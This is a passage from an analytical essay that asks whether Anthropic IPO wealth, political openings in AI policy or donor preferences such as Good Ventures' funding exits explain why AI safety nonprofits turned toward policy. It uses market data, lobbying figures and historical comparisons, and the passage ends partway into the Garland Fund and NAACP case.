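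The wealth from Anthropic shares also went to people who already had strong views about AI. Many of Anthropic's employees joined because they expected AI to change the world, whereas FTX's customers and creditors had no special opinion on alignment. When employees first sold shares, in February 2026, the company let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion worth. Investors then valued it at $380 billion. According to Transformer, buyers struggled to find willing sellers. Those who refused to sell probably expected the price to rise, which is itself a forecast about AI. A gift from such a donor can therefore reflect new wealth, an old belief and a personal preference at once.

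Some movements in the share price are less closely tied to AI progress. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) describes how prospective buyers lowered their valuations before the listing. In early October they thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. They lowered this to between $1.4 and $1.5 trillion after a company briefing on its finances, and discussed $1.2 to $1.3 trillion after the Nasdaq 100 index fell 6.4 percent on 5 November. The first reduction came from news about Anthropic, but the second came largely from a fall in the whole market, so a researcher could treat the second as a loss of wealth with little new information about the technology.

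Even this is only a moderately clean test, since investors in technology companies were also asking whether spending on AI would ever pay off. A market fall of a few days also won't change a nonprofit's strategy. To learn much, we would need a long slump caused by something like interest rates while AI kept improving. If the nonprofits kept expanding through it, their beliefs or the political opening would be a more likely explanation than their donors' wealth.

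### Who can give, and when

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83 each, and that the price closed the first day at $97.17. Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged 80 percent of their shares to philanthropy.

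According to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, Anthropic's filing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable and leaves the timing and recipients open. Founders often keep their shares to keep control, but that isn't an obstacle here. The seven founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters through a special share, and each can give away up to 98 percent of his or her own stock and still help decide how to vote the special share.

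The founders own about 1.69 billion shares, so we can calculate the value of the pledge at any price.

| When | Price per share | Value of the founders' pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Last private price before the listing | about $59 | $79 billion |
| Offer price | $83.00 | $112 billion |
| Close on 19 November | $97.17 | $131 billion |
| Lowest trade on 25 November | $73.85 | $100 billion |
| Close on 27 November | $91.88 | $124 billion |
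| During trading at the start of December | $109.88 | $149 billion |

The shares first fell below their offer price on 24 November (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). The prices for the next few days come from a German market report, *Anthropic Aktie*, and the latest one comes from AskTraders' *Anthropic Shares Trade 32% Above $83 IPO Price*. The latest is a mid-afternoon price from a site for speculators, so it is the least reliable figure in the table. Even without it, the pledge lost and regained more than $20 billion in value in just over a week, so a nonprofit would be unwise to plan around any single row.

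Employees have an added incentive to give because Anthropic matches their gifts of shares, according to KSL. The company's matching gifts are in Class N stock. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says this stock has no vote on most matters but generally converts to ordinary stock when the holder sells it to an outsider. The company also plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. The fund may support nonprofits or give money directly to groups of people, including workers affected by AI, so much of it may never reach an AI safety organization.

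Most of this wealth is still subject to a lock-up, an agreement by insiders not to sell or transfer their shares for a set time after the listing. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* gives the prospectus's schedule for releasing the shares in stages. Some employees were allowed to sell up to 316 million shares on the first trading day. The next stage opens on 15 December 2026. The largest, of up to 3 billion shares, opens after Anthropic reports its results for the first quarter of 2027, or on 17 May at the latest.

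The founders must wait longer, until the company's third-quarter results or about a year after the listing, whichever comes first, but they may transfer up to 29 percent of their shares when the large spring stage opens. Those shares would be worth about $41 billion at the offer price.

### A test for the spring of 2027

The value of Anthropic equity depends on progress in AI, but when shareholders can give it away depends mainly on an agreement with some banks. Donations could therefore become possible in May 2027 without any change in the technology. If nonprofits suddenly expand then, and no new model or hearing explains it, the likely cause is money.

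An observer can make the test much more convincing by fixing its terms beforehand, as medical researchers do when they register a trial. Before 15 December 2026, she could choose a list of nonprofits and record how many people each employs in research, policy and communication, which jobs each is advertising, and whether each has donors at Anthropic. METR, which turns down money from AI companies, would be a useful comparison. She would also write down what each explanation predicts, so that she couldn't make up a story to fit the results afterwards.

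| Explanation | Before the large spring release | After it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money shock | More planning and fundraising, but few long commitments | Hiring rises, mostly at groups with donors at Anthropic; global health charities grow as well | Groups with and without such donors grow equally |
| Belief revision | Plans change after new forecasts or AI results, whoever pays | No particular change in May | A jump in May with no news about AI |
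| Political opening | Policy plans follow bills, hearings and elections | Policy plans still follow them | Policy hiring jumps while Congress is idle |
| Donor preference | Groups soften or drop work that Anthropic's staff dislike | Favored work grows and unwelcome work doesn't | Unwelcome work grows just as fast |

Global health can again serve as a comparison. If charities that fight malaria or send cash to poor households expand in the same months as AI safety groups, new wealth explains both. If only the AI safety groups expand, we should suspect a change of belief, a political opening, or donors who prefer to fund AI safety.

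The main difficulty is that people have expected this money for a long time. Transformer reported that members of the effective altruism community were discussing a listing, and the donations that might follow, in December 2025. On 1 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it had submitted a confidential draft of its filing, and the following month Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell. Dating the gain in wealth from the listing in November would put it four months after the increase in giving that it caused.

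Other donors may respond early too. Suppose a charity expects $2 million this year and $10 million next year, when Anthropic's employees can give. A donor with $500,000 can raise the charity's budget by 25 percent this year or by 5 percent next year. She will probably do more good by giving now, and the charity will grow before Anthropic's employees have given it anything.

Anticipation makes the effect in May look smaller than it is:

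*measured jump = total effect of the money × (1 − share that came early)*

If the new wealth leads a nonprofit to hire 20 policy staff, and it hires 12 of them before May, an observer who compares the months before and after May will find an effect of only 8 hires. A nonprofit with ample savings and complete confidence in its donors could hire all 20 before May. The observer would then find no effect and might wrongly conclude that the money had made no difference.

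Most nonprofits probably won't go that far. KSL quotes the director of Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on wild animal welfare, as expecting "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy. But he also thought that effective altruists had learned not to depend too heavily on one funder. He was getting to know the advisers who help wealthy employees plan their giving, which costs little. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, had gone further. It had raised investments to build a supply of mobile phones, which future recipients will need to receive the money. The observer should record inexpensive preparations separately from salaries and multi-year contracts. If the money explanation is right, the preparations should come first and most of the contracts after May.

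The money may also arrive late. Many donors will use donor-advised funds, accounts that let them put in shares now and choose the charities later. Few technology executives have given away most of their fortunes, and some of Anthropic's employees will be too busy to choose recipients this year or next. A test that stopped in the summer of 2027 could miss most of the effect, so it should run until at least the end of 2028. By then, much else will have happened in AI and in Washington, which will make the effect of the money harder to isolate.

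The staged releases help a little, because a coincidence becomes less likely if hiring rises after several of them and rises most after the largest. Under Financial Express's schedule, holders can sell up to about 15.5 billion shares, including roughly 5.7 billion in stages scheduled before the first-quarter release or counted from the annual results. These upper limits cover every kind of insider, including investors who will donate nothing, so they are only a rough guide to how much money charities might receive at each stage.

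An observer could avoid much of the trouble with dates by asking each nonprofit, before the main release, for two budgets for 2028, one with the money from Anthropic's employees and one without it. If a group would spend 40 percent on policy either way, the money affects how much work it does but not what kind, and any turn toward policy must have another cause. If policy would take 60 percent of the larger budget and 30 percent of the smaller one, the money also affects the kind of work. The directors might misjudge what they would do, or give the answer they think donors want to hear, but they would have to answer before they knew which budget they would get.

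## The political opening after ChatGPT, and what happened when it narrowed

If nonprofits turned to policy because officials were suddenly willing to listen, they should have turned at least partly back to research when officials stopped listening. If they turned to policy because they had lost hope in research, a less friendly government gave them no reason to return to it. Checking whether an effect disappears along with its supposed cause is a reversal test. It requires a measure of the political opening that doesn't depend on what the nonprofits did, and a date when the opening narrowed. The date is harder to establish, because the White House turned against AI regulation in January 2025 and most state legislatures did not.

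### How an issue reaches government

The standard account of political openings comes from John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarize it, policymaking has three streams. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as a problem government should address. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and the balance of power among politicians. A policy window is a chance, often brief, to join the three streams, and advocates with a proposal ready are best placed to use it.

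Kingdon's theory explains how issues get onto the government's agenda, a stage well before any law is passed. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg report in *Alive and Kicking at 40* that scholars have since applied it to later stages of policymaking. But they have rarely applied it to technology, as *Looking through a policy window* notes, so there are few earlier cases from which to estimate how long an opening for AI policy should last.

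If the theory is right, advocates should change their strategy as political openings come and go, even when their view of the danger stays the same. Suppose a group puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent and thinks a federal law would halve it. In a quiet year, the group's lobbying raises the chance of that law by a tenth of a percentage point, which lowers the risk by 0.005 points. During an opening, the same work raises the chance of the law by a full point and lowers the risk by 0.05 points. The work is then ten times as valuable, although the group's risk estimate hasn't changed. The group should therefore save money and keep its proposal up to date in quiet years, spend heavily while the window is open, and cut back when it closes.

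### Measuring the opening

Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said it did was 37 percent in 2021, 38 percent in 2022, and 52 percent in the summer of 2023, when Pew surveyed 11,201 adults, according to Campus Technology's *Pew Research* (2023). *Concerns About Artificial Intelligence on the Rise*, from the partisan site America's New Majority Project, dates the 2022 poll to December, when ChatGPT had been out for a few weeks at most. Nearly all of the increase therefore came in the following eight months.

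| Measure | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans more concerned than excited about AI | 38% | 52% | – | 50% | 52% |
| Witnesses at congressional hearings on AI | 18 | 131 | – | 102 | – |
| State laws on AI passed that year | – | 49 | 131 | 150 | – |

The later polls come from Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) and *Young adults concerned about AI*. The counts of witnesses and of 2025 state laws come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and the earlier counts of laws come from its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* defines an AI law differently but also finds a rise, from 99 laws in 2024 to 144 in 2025, while the number of bills nearly doubled from 634 to 1,208. The opening extended beyond the United States. Stanford HAI's *Policy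 and Governance* reports that mentions of AI in legislative proceedings kept rising across 75 major countries.

These figures probably overstate the opening for people who worry about extinction. Pew asked about daily life, and many of the state laws deal with chatbots or faked images. One of the state laws, Montana's Right to Compute Act, limits what the government may restrict. In the autumn of 2023, President Biden signed an executive order with reporting requirements for advanced models, and Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. These events are better evidence that officials were taking the largest risks seriously.

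The Future of Life Institute's pause letter and the statement on extinction both appeared before Pew's 2023 poll, so advocates may have created some of the concern behind the political opening that they later responded to.

Lobbying is a useful comparison because most companies that hire lobbyists have no particular fear of an AI catastrophe. According to Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026), the number of lobbyists working on AI was fairly steady from 2020 until the end of 2022, when it was 1,672, but it had passed 6,000 by 2025. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that by then more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists did some work on AI, though for many it was one issue among several. If so many businesses and trade groups could turn to AI policy without becoming more afraid of AI, a nonprofit could have too. The comparison is imperfect because companies also had new products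 to sell and protect, and MIRI did not.

The businesses also competed with safety advocates for officials' attention. *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing* (Zhang and Taeihagh, 2024) treats ChatGPT's launch as a "focusing event", a sudden event that draws attention to an issue, but argues that the launch further concentrated power in the largest technology companies. Industry's share of witnesses at AI hearings rose from 13 percent in the Congress of 2017–2018 to 37 percent in the one that began in 2025. The share from the category that includes nonprofits also rose, from 26 to 38 percent, while the shares of government officials and academics fell.

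### When it narrowed, and where

| Date | Event | Effect on the opening |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Biden signs his executive order on AI | Wider |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park summit | Wider |
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models | Narrower |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes Biden's order | Narrower |
| February 2025 | The United States and Britain decline to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit | Narrower |
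| July 2025 | The Senate removes a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a spending bill | Stays open in the states |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53, which makes large developers disclose safety protocols and report incidents | Wider in California |
| December 2025 | Trump orders federal agencies to challenge state AI laws | Narrower |
| May 2026 | The administration is reportedly considering government vetting of new models | Wider |
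| June 2026 | Two members of Congress, one from each party, publish a draft AI bill | Wider in Congress, narrower in the states |
| November 2026 | Democrats win both houses of Congress | Wider from January 2027 |

In Kingdon's terms, the politics stream changed in January 2025 but the problem stream did not. Americans were about as worried in June 2025 as they had been two years earlier. Congress heard 22 percent fewer witnesses on AI than in 2023, but still more than five times as many as in 2022. Senators rejected the ban on state regulation 99 to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). The opening had narrowed mainly in the White House and in international diplomacy. Even the Paris summit is an uncertain sign of this, because sixty countries signed its declaration on inclusive and ethical AI.

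Industry money was another obstacle. OpenAI spent $1.8 million on federal lobbying in 2024 and almost as much in the first half of 2025, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) describes Leading the Future, a political committee whose donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. The committee planned to spend up to $125 million in 2026 to help elect candidates who want a single national set of AI rules. Meta announced another $65 million for state races. Legislators who might have welcomed a safety bill in 2023 now had to consider whether supporting one would draw a well-funded opponent in their next election.

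Trump's December 2025 order also threatened the political opening in the states. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that governors and lawmakers in both parties objected. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, insisted that his state would keep regulating AI. By the following spring, the Justice Department had set up a task force to challenge state laws, but the Commerce Department's list of objectionable state laws was stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

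The same article describes a partial reversal in Washington. In May 2026, after previews of Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears about cyberattacks, the administration was reportedly considering a rule requiring developers to get government clearance before releasing some advanced models. A month later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published their 269-page draft. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would make the largest developers hire independent auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. It would also bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. In September, lawmakers were showing a broader willingness to regulate, although McDaniel warned in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026)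 that the process might be slow.

The federal opening therefore stayed narrow for about sixteen months, from January 2025 to May 2026. That is little time for a nonprofit to notice the change, decide that it will last and dismantle a program.

### What the organizations did

The Center for AI Policy is the closest thing to a direct test, because its founders created it explicitly to use the political opening. *Introducing the Center for AI Policy* says they wanted to "harness the current energy to pass meaningful legislation this policy window" and to build a coalition for the future. But even this group also based its case on a belief about AI, that governments would probably have to prevent unsafe AI development for several years to avoid a catastrophe.

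It did not retreat when Trump took office. According to Legis1, which compiles lobbying disclosures, the Center spent $77,591 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2025 and $483,720 in all since late 2023. If we count the last quarter of 2023 as a full one, its earlier average was about $81,000 a quarter. (The figures are approximate. Legis1 credits one of the Center's lobbyists with more than the Center's entire total, perhaps because she had other clients.)

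Green-Lowe, the Center's executive director, then wrote that its traditional donors would not pay for it to continue and that it would have to close unless it raised more money within 30 days. It did close, partly because of hiring mistakes. The staff wanted to carry on, but the donors stopped funding them. The timing alone therefore doesn't show that political opportunity explained both the lobbying group's launch during the opening and its closure after the opening narrowed. Some donors may have thought that lobbying had become less promising under Trump, but they may equally have doubted this particular group or preferred research all along.

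Two larger groups were still growing quickly when the opening began to narrow. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which promotes policies to reduce large-scale risks from AI, spent about $139,000 in 2023 and $2.39 million in 2024, according to Siviq, a site that displays nonprofits' tax returns. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which advises and lobbies policymakers, raised about $502,000 in 2023 and $5.2 million in 2024, according to Lucido Data's *Americans for Responsible Innovation Ltd*. The group spent $2.59 million in 2024, according to Siviq, and reported $230,000 of lobbying in a filing that the U.S. Senate (2024) published that October.

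These returns cover 2024, so they don't show what either group did after Trump's inauguration. American nonprofits can file a return as late as November of the following year, and the public may wait months longer to see it. But the returns show how far budgets can lag behind events. Public concern and the number of congressional hearings rose most sharply in 2023, while the Action Fund's spending grew seventeenfold in 2024, partly because it was a new organization. A group that raised money because of the 2023 hearings might still have been filling jobs in 2025, even if its leaders had already noticed that the White House was no longer interested.

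MIRI did not scale back either, and expected to spend about 30 percent more in 2025 than in 2022. Its book for the general public and its draft international agreement depend less on a friendly White House than a federal bill does, although the halt MIRI proposes would eventually need American support.

Some groups pursued state legislation. Encode AI and the Secure AI Project hired lobbyists in Nebraska within days of each other in early January, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*, which is hostile to both groups. A spokesman for the Secure AI Project said that elected officials had shown interest in AI safety laws, probably in large part because the public supported safeguards. The state work looks like a response to opportunity, because a higher estimate of AI risk is not a reason to choose state lobbying over federal lobbying. Encode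 AI was adding state work to its federal work, since U.S. Senate records list it as a federal lobbying client from March 2025, just after the Paris summit.

The biggest increase was in election spending. Public First, a network of political committees that supports stricter AI regulation, hoped in early 2026 to raise $50 million, including $20 million that Anthropic had pledged. By the end of June its advocacy arm had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Of this, $20 million had arrived in the previous ten days. Its organizers credited a backlash against the industry's committees, which had just helped defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a congressional primary.

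### Why persistence proves little

Most of these groups continued or expanded their policy work while the federal opening was narrow. This may support the view that changed beliefs drove the original shift, but several other causes could have kept the work going.

One of them is reserves. At the end of 2024, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund had net assets of about $1.76 million, enough for nearly nine months at that year's rate of spending. Americans for Responsible Innovation had total assets of $3.5 million, more than a year's spending. Both groups could have continued well into 2025 without raising more money, whatever their staff thought about Congress or AI.

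Hired staff also make a program hard to reverse. A lobbyist may need a year to get to know the aides who write AI bills, and most of that knowledge leaves with her. Green-Lowe warned that closing the Center would damage its relationships with Congress and make things harder for later advocates. A group that expects another opening in two years may therefore do better to keep its lobbyist through the quiet period than to dismiss her and hire a new one later. But nonprofit directors may also keep a program because of sunk costs (money already spent, which should not affect the decision), especially if they have told donors that the program is essential. An outsider would struggle to tell which reason they had.

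A growing budget can hide a retreat from policy work. Suppose a nonprofit with a budget of 100 spends 43 on policy during an opening, and its leaders cut policy's share to 30 percent when the opening narrows. If new donations have meanwhile raised the budget to 160, policy spending rises to 48. The leaders have responded to the narrower opening as Kingdon would predict, but an observer who counted only dollars or lobbyists would see expansion. Public First's fundraising makes this a practical concern for the field as a whole.

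The reversal test also assumes that policy work becomes less valuable when officials turn hostile. This is true of passing new laws, but defending existing ones can become more valuable. Suppose lobbying in a friendly year raises the chance of a new safety law by one percentage point, and lobbying in a hostile year lowers the chance that Congress will void an equally good existing law by two points. Lobbying is then more valuable in the hostile year. The fight over the ban on state regulation and the rush of donations after Bores's defeat both fit this description. Advocates can increase their efforts in response to political setbacks without changing their beliefs about AI.

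Some invented probabilities show why a year of persistence is weak evidence that a group's beliefs changed. Suppose a group whose beliefs had changed would keep up its policy work through a hostile year 90 percent of the time, and a group that was only following an opening would do so 75 percent of the time, for the reasons above. Persistence would then favor changed beliefs by a ratio of only 1.2, while cutting the work would favor the other explanation by 2.5. Over four hostile years, groups of the second kind would run out of reserves and excuses. Perhaps only 30 percent of them would persist, and if the first kind still persisted 90 percent of the time, persistence would favor changed beliefs by a ratio of 3. The narrowing that began in 2025 ended too early to provide that kind of evidence.

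### The new Congress and the money of 2027

The political opening is about to widen again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027. More than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates, and two-thirds expected AI to do society more harm than good.

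The election was a better measure of voters' opinions than of the two rival funding networks' power. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, but many of them held safe seats and had little record on AI. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) point out in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that both networks largely stayed out of the general election after fighting each other in the primaries.

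A friendlier Congress may still pass nothing. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have, and Trump can veto any that pass. Some incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take part of their jurisdiction. But even hearings that produce no legislation create work for nonprofits, since somebody has to brief the members and suggest witnesses.

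This timing weakens the test of the effect of Anthropic's money proposed for spring 2027. Many of the company's employees can first give away most of their shares that May. If nonprofits hire more policy staff then, the cause may be the new donations or the fact that Congress has spent four months planning hearings. The effects of FTX's collapse and ChatGPT's release in 2022 are hard to separate for the same reason.

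State politics can help separate changed beliefs from changed circumstances. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November, while control of many others stayed the same. An organization has the same donors and the same beliefs about AI wherever it works, so an observer can compare its effort in the states that changed with its effort in those that didn't. Suppose a nonprofit has two people working on each group of states now, and a year later has five on the states that changed and three on the rest. The extra person in the unchanged states could reflect new money, a change of belief or the mood in Washington. The states that changed gained three people, two more than the rest, and those two probably reflect the local opening.

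Party control is only a rough guide to that opening. DeSantis defied Trump over AI regulation, and Encode AI thought Republican-run Nebraska was worth hiring a lobbyist for. An observer would do better to sort states by whether their new legislative leaders had promised to act on AI, and to do so before the nonprofits choose where to hire.

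## Testimony and archives on donor influence

Spending records don't show whether a donor disliked some work or thought it had little value, so an observer needs to know what the donor said or wrote about the choice. Donors seldom say much, but Dustin Moskovitz explained one such decision at length in 2024, and historians can now read letters from the people who negotiated a grant to the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) in 1930.

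### What Good Ventures stopped funding

In *An update from Good Ventures*, posted on 14 June 2024, Berger (2024) told effective altruists that Open Philanthropy's main funder was narrowing its interests. Good Ventures would leave "a handful of sub-causes" that received less than 5 percent of its annual grants and less than 10 percent of the money in any one focus area. By default, it would also enter no new causes in the near term. The post didn't name the sub-causes. A commenter listed wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, gene editing, and "digital minds", the question of whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally.

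The foundation had expanded quickly, and each new cause took more of its leaders' time and energy than they had planned for. They now wanted fewer strategies, ones in which they felt "more bought in". They stressed that they, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision, and that it did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. They thought they were very likely passing up significant opportunities to do good.

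The kind words about grantees are weak evidence, because a donor might say the same to people whose work it thought poor. The admission about lost opportunities is better evidence, because Good Ventures had hired advisers to find the grants that would do the most good and was now conceding it would turn some of them down. Berger's post supports this. He apologized to the grantees and gave digital minds as an example of a new area his staff had wanted to explore but Good Ventures did not plan to fund.

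### Attention, responsibility and conviction

Moskovitz answered questions in the discussion under Berger's post. (He has since deleted his account, so his comments now appear as anonymous, but other commenters addressed him by name.) He said that every area he funded took some of his energy, which was harder to spare when he lacked conviction. He was anxious about retribution for his political work that year, but he believed in that work. He had long considered whether to fund insect welfare instead of the welfare of chickens, cows and pigs, but nobody had yet convinced him.

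This helps explain why donors dropped small areas first. Suppose one area receives $2 million a year and does 3 units of good per dollar, while another receives $50 million and does 2 units per dollar. Each takes 50 hours of the donor's time. The small area produces 6 million units of good for those hours, and the large one produces 100 million. A donor who is short of time will drop the small area, even though it does more good per dollar.

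Moskovitz also felt responsible for what people did with his money, and he didn't want to discover that he had paid to give a platform to somebody he loathed. In 2019 he had funded a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. Many people in the city still blamed Moskovitz for Boudin, even though he hadn't voted for him. He had once suggested endowing an independent grantmaker so that critics would blame someone else, but his team persuaded him that they would still blame him.

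He was willing to do somewhat less good to avoid this. He no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationalist community, a group that overlaps with effective altruism and values open argument, "even if it seems to have positive EV" (expected value).

Several people attributed all this to public relations alone. Oliver Habryka, head of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, guessed that the couple had strong opinions about work that might harm their reputation or was "weird" in some other damaging way. Moskovitz first called this basically right, then withdrew his answer because readers thought he meant only reputation. He objected that energy, attention and political influence run out sooner than capital. Another commenter noted that most of the past year's bad press concerned work Good Ventures would keep funding. Moskovitz agreed that bad press would continue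 but thought less exposure would reduce it, so reputation was at least part of his motive.

His comments separate preference from estimated value less cleanly than the foundation's statement did. His doubts about insects seem to be partly about how much good the work does. He also worried that research on digital minds would make people think AI safety was mainly about conscious machines turning on us, as in the *Terminator* films. That is a belief about the work's effects, including on other projects. He also said he didn't sufficiently trust Open Philanthropy's judgment. He described the areas he cut as combining "low conviction" with the "highest pain potential". Only the pain clearly counts as donor preference, but without it, it's hard to explain why he gave up work he thought had positive expected value.

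### A partial reversal

On 1 October 2025 Berger added an update to the same discussion, saying that Good Ventures was now open to funding work on digital minds. It would also consider, case by case, a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work and a few smaller areas, such as research on the long-term future. Berger didn't think this was a huge change, because Open Philanthropy was increasingly working with other donors.

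His staff were already interested in digital minds in June 2024, so their interest doesn't explain why money became available sixteen months later. Moskovitz, the donor, had changed, though Berger did not say how. He may have come to value the work more, or Moskovitz may just have had more time for it.

Right-of-center AI policy is a harder case. Luke Muehlhauser wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that a shortage of promising projects, not money, was holding this work back. He said that millions of dollars were available, perhaps tens of millions, but that years of searching had turned up only a few projects that met Open Philanthropy's bar. Yet Berger's update implies that Good Ventures had previously been unwilling to consider some of this work. Both accounts may be right. If conservatives had heard that the donor was reluctant, some might never have applied, leaving the staff with few good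 projects to choose from.

### How far the effect spread

The exits were too small to have moved the field toward policy directly. If a funder spends a third of its AI budget on policy and the rest on research, moving 10 percent of the budget from research to policy would raise policy's share from 33 to 43 percent. In the earlier model of a funder with three causes, tripling the donor's weight on policy raised that share to 60 percent. Good Ventures also planned to keep increasing its grants in its existing focus areas, and Moskovitz thought AI safety deserved more of the couple's attention. The exits show that a donor's preferences can override his advisers' estimates, but not that those preferences caused the larger shifts.

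Habryka thought the indirect effects were much larger. He believed Good Ventures had blacklisted certain methods, associations and conclusions rather than simply choosing fewer priorities, and that this would make people afraid to follow their arguments wherever they led. In a podcast interview, he said a project now had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with the donor to argue for exceptions. Open Philanthropy declined to send a guest but replied in writing.

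Moskovitz accepted part of this. He wrote that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions", that he had not intended it, and that he would try to reduce it. But he didn't work in Open Philanthropy's office and was relying on Habryka's impression of how the staff felt, so his concession adds little independent evidence. Habryka also had a grievance, because Open Philanthropy had stopped funding everything Lightcone did apart from LessWrong, and he understood that even its AI safety work was no longer eligible.

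Berger was more guarded, writing that his staff had always needed approval for their grants and would now face somewhat more constraints. Habryka replied that the staff would call this a huge shift and say they could no longer make a non-trivial share of their most valuable grants. Berger agreed with "non-trivial" but called "huge" a matter of judgment. Habryka offered to bet on the results of a staff survey. Such a survey, especially an anonymous one, would have been much better evidence than either man's impression.

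Other commenters doubted that the preferences were only the donor's. One suspected, citing conversations with people close to Open Philanthropy, that some of its leaders also wanted to drop these areas. The commenter had heard that staff were told to stop the work rather than look for another funder. Berger, who had twice invited new funders to get in touch, answered that Open Philanthropy would work in these areas if one appeared. The commenter then became somewhat more optimistic. If the commenter's suspicion was right, "the donor decided" was partly a convenient explanation for advisers who agreed with him.

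Habryka said Moskovitz grew more concerned about his reputation between mid-2023 and early 2024. Even if the rest of Habryka's account is right, that concern came too late to explain the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, and probably too late to explain MIRI's turn to politics, which began in spring 2023.

The exits helped cause one strategy shift, at Open Philanthropy itself. *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* describes advising other donors as a long-held ambition that the organization could finally pursue because Good Ventures was approaching its intended level of spending. In June 2024, Berger had also written that Good Ventures' decision to exit had accelerated these plans, and that relying so heavily on one funder was a structural risk. In November 2025, Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving, partly to distinguish itself from Good Ventures.

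### PauseAI US and Anthropic's interests

Holly Elmore makes a more serious accusation, that Coefficient Giving refuses to fund her protest group in order to serve Anthropic's interests. The accusation isn't absurd, since a pause in AI development would hurt Anthropic and Moskovitz's foundation holds shares in the company.

Transformer printed a general statement from Coefficient Giving about working with more donors and finding "high-impact giving opportunities", but it printed no reply to Elmore. In October 2025 the funder had conceded that it held a large share of the philanthropic money for AI safety and had asked others to correct its blind spots. Those remarks are consistent with either an honest misjudgment of protest groups or a conflict of interest.

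The best public evidence against Elmore's account is Moskovitz's gift to MIRI, whose proposed halt to AI development would harm Anthropic at least as much as anything PauseAI US proposes. A donor protecting the company would be unlikely to fund that. But the gift shows only what Moskovitz was willing to fund, not how Coefficient Giving's staff choose their grants. MIRI also writes books and drafts treaties, while PauseAI US organizes protests, and Moskovitz might dislike being responsible for protests even if he owned no shares in any AI company.

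Internal records could separate these explanations, beginning with whether PauseAI US had applied at all.

| Record | Staff thought the protests ineffective | The donor disliked protests | The funder was protecting Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo on PauseAI US | Low estimate of impact, with reasons | Good estimate, then a note that the donor would object | Good estimate, then concern about harm to the company |
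| Applications from other protest groups | Refused if their tactics also looked weak | Refused in every cause | Approved if they targeted Anthropic's rivals |
| Messages between staff and donor | Little about this grant | Discussion of embarrassment or responsibility | Discussion of Anthropic's business or share price |

Even these records might not be conclusive. Staff who already know what a donor dislikes may give a project a low score without mentioning the donor. A memo written before they learned of the donor's objection would be more trustworthy than one written afterwards.

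### The Garland Fund and the NAACP

Historians have records of this kind for an older case, the Garland Fund. In 1920 Charles Garland, aged 21, refused an inheritance of about $1 million. Roger Baldwin, who had just founded the American Civil Liberties Union, persuaded him to accept it and give it away. Baldwin incorporated the fund in 1922. Garland told the directors not to use the money to control their grantees' policies.

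The NAACP, the country's leading civil rights organization, was then campaigning mainly against lynching. It later became famous for its lawsuits against segregated schools, which ended in the Supreme Court's 1954 decision in *Brown v. Board of Education*. Francis argues in *The Price of Civil Rights* that the Garland Fund's money caused this shift, through a process she calls "movement capture". She read the minutes of the NAACP's board from 1911 to 1940 and recorded how often its members discussed violence, labor, education and voting. Violence was the most discussed of the four every year until 1931, after which discussion of education rose sharply.

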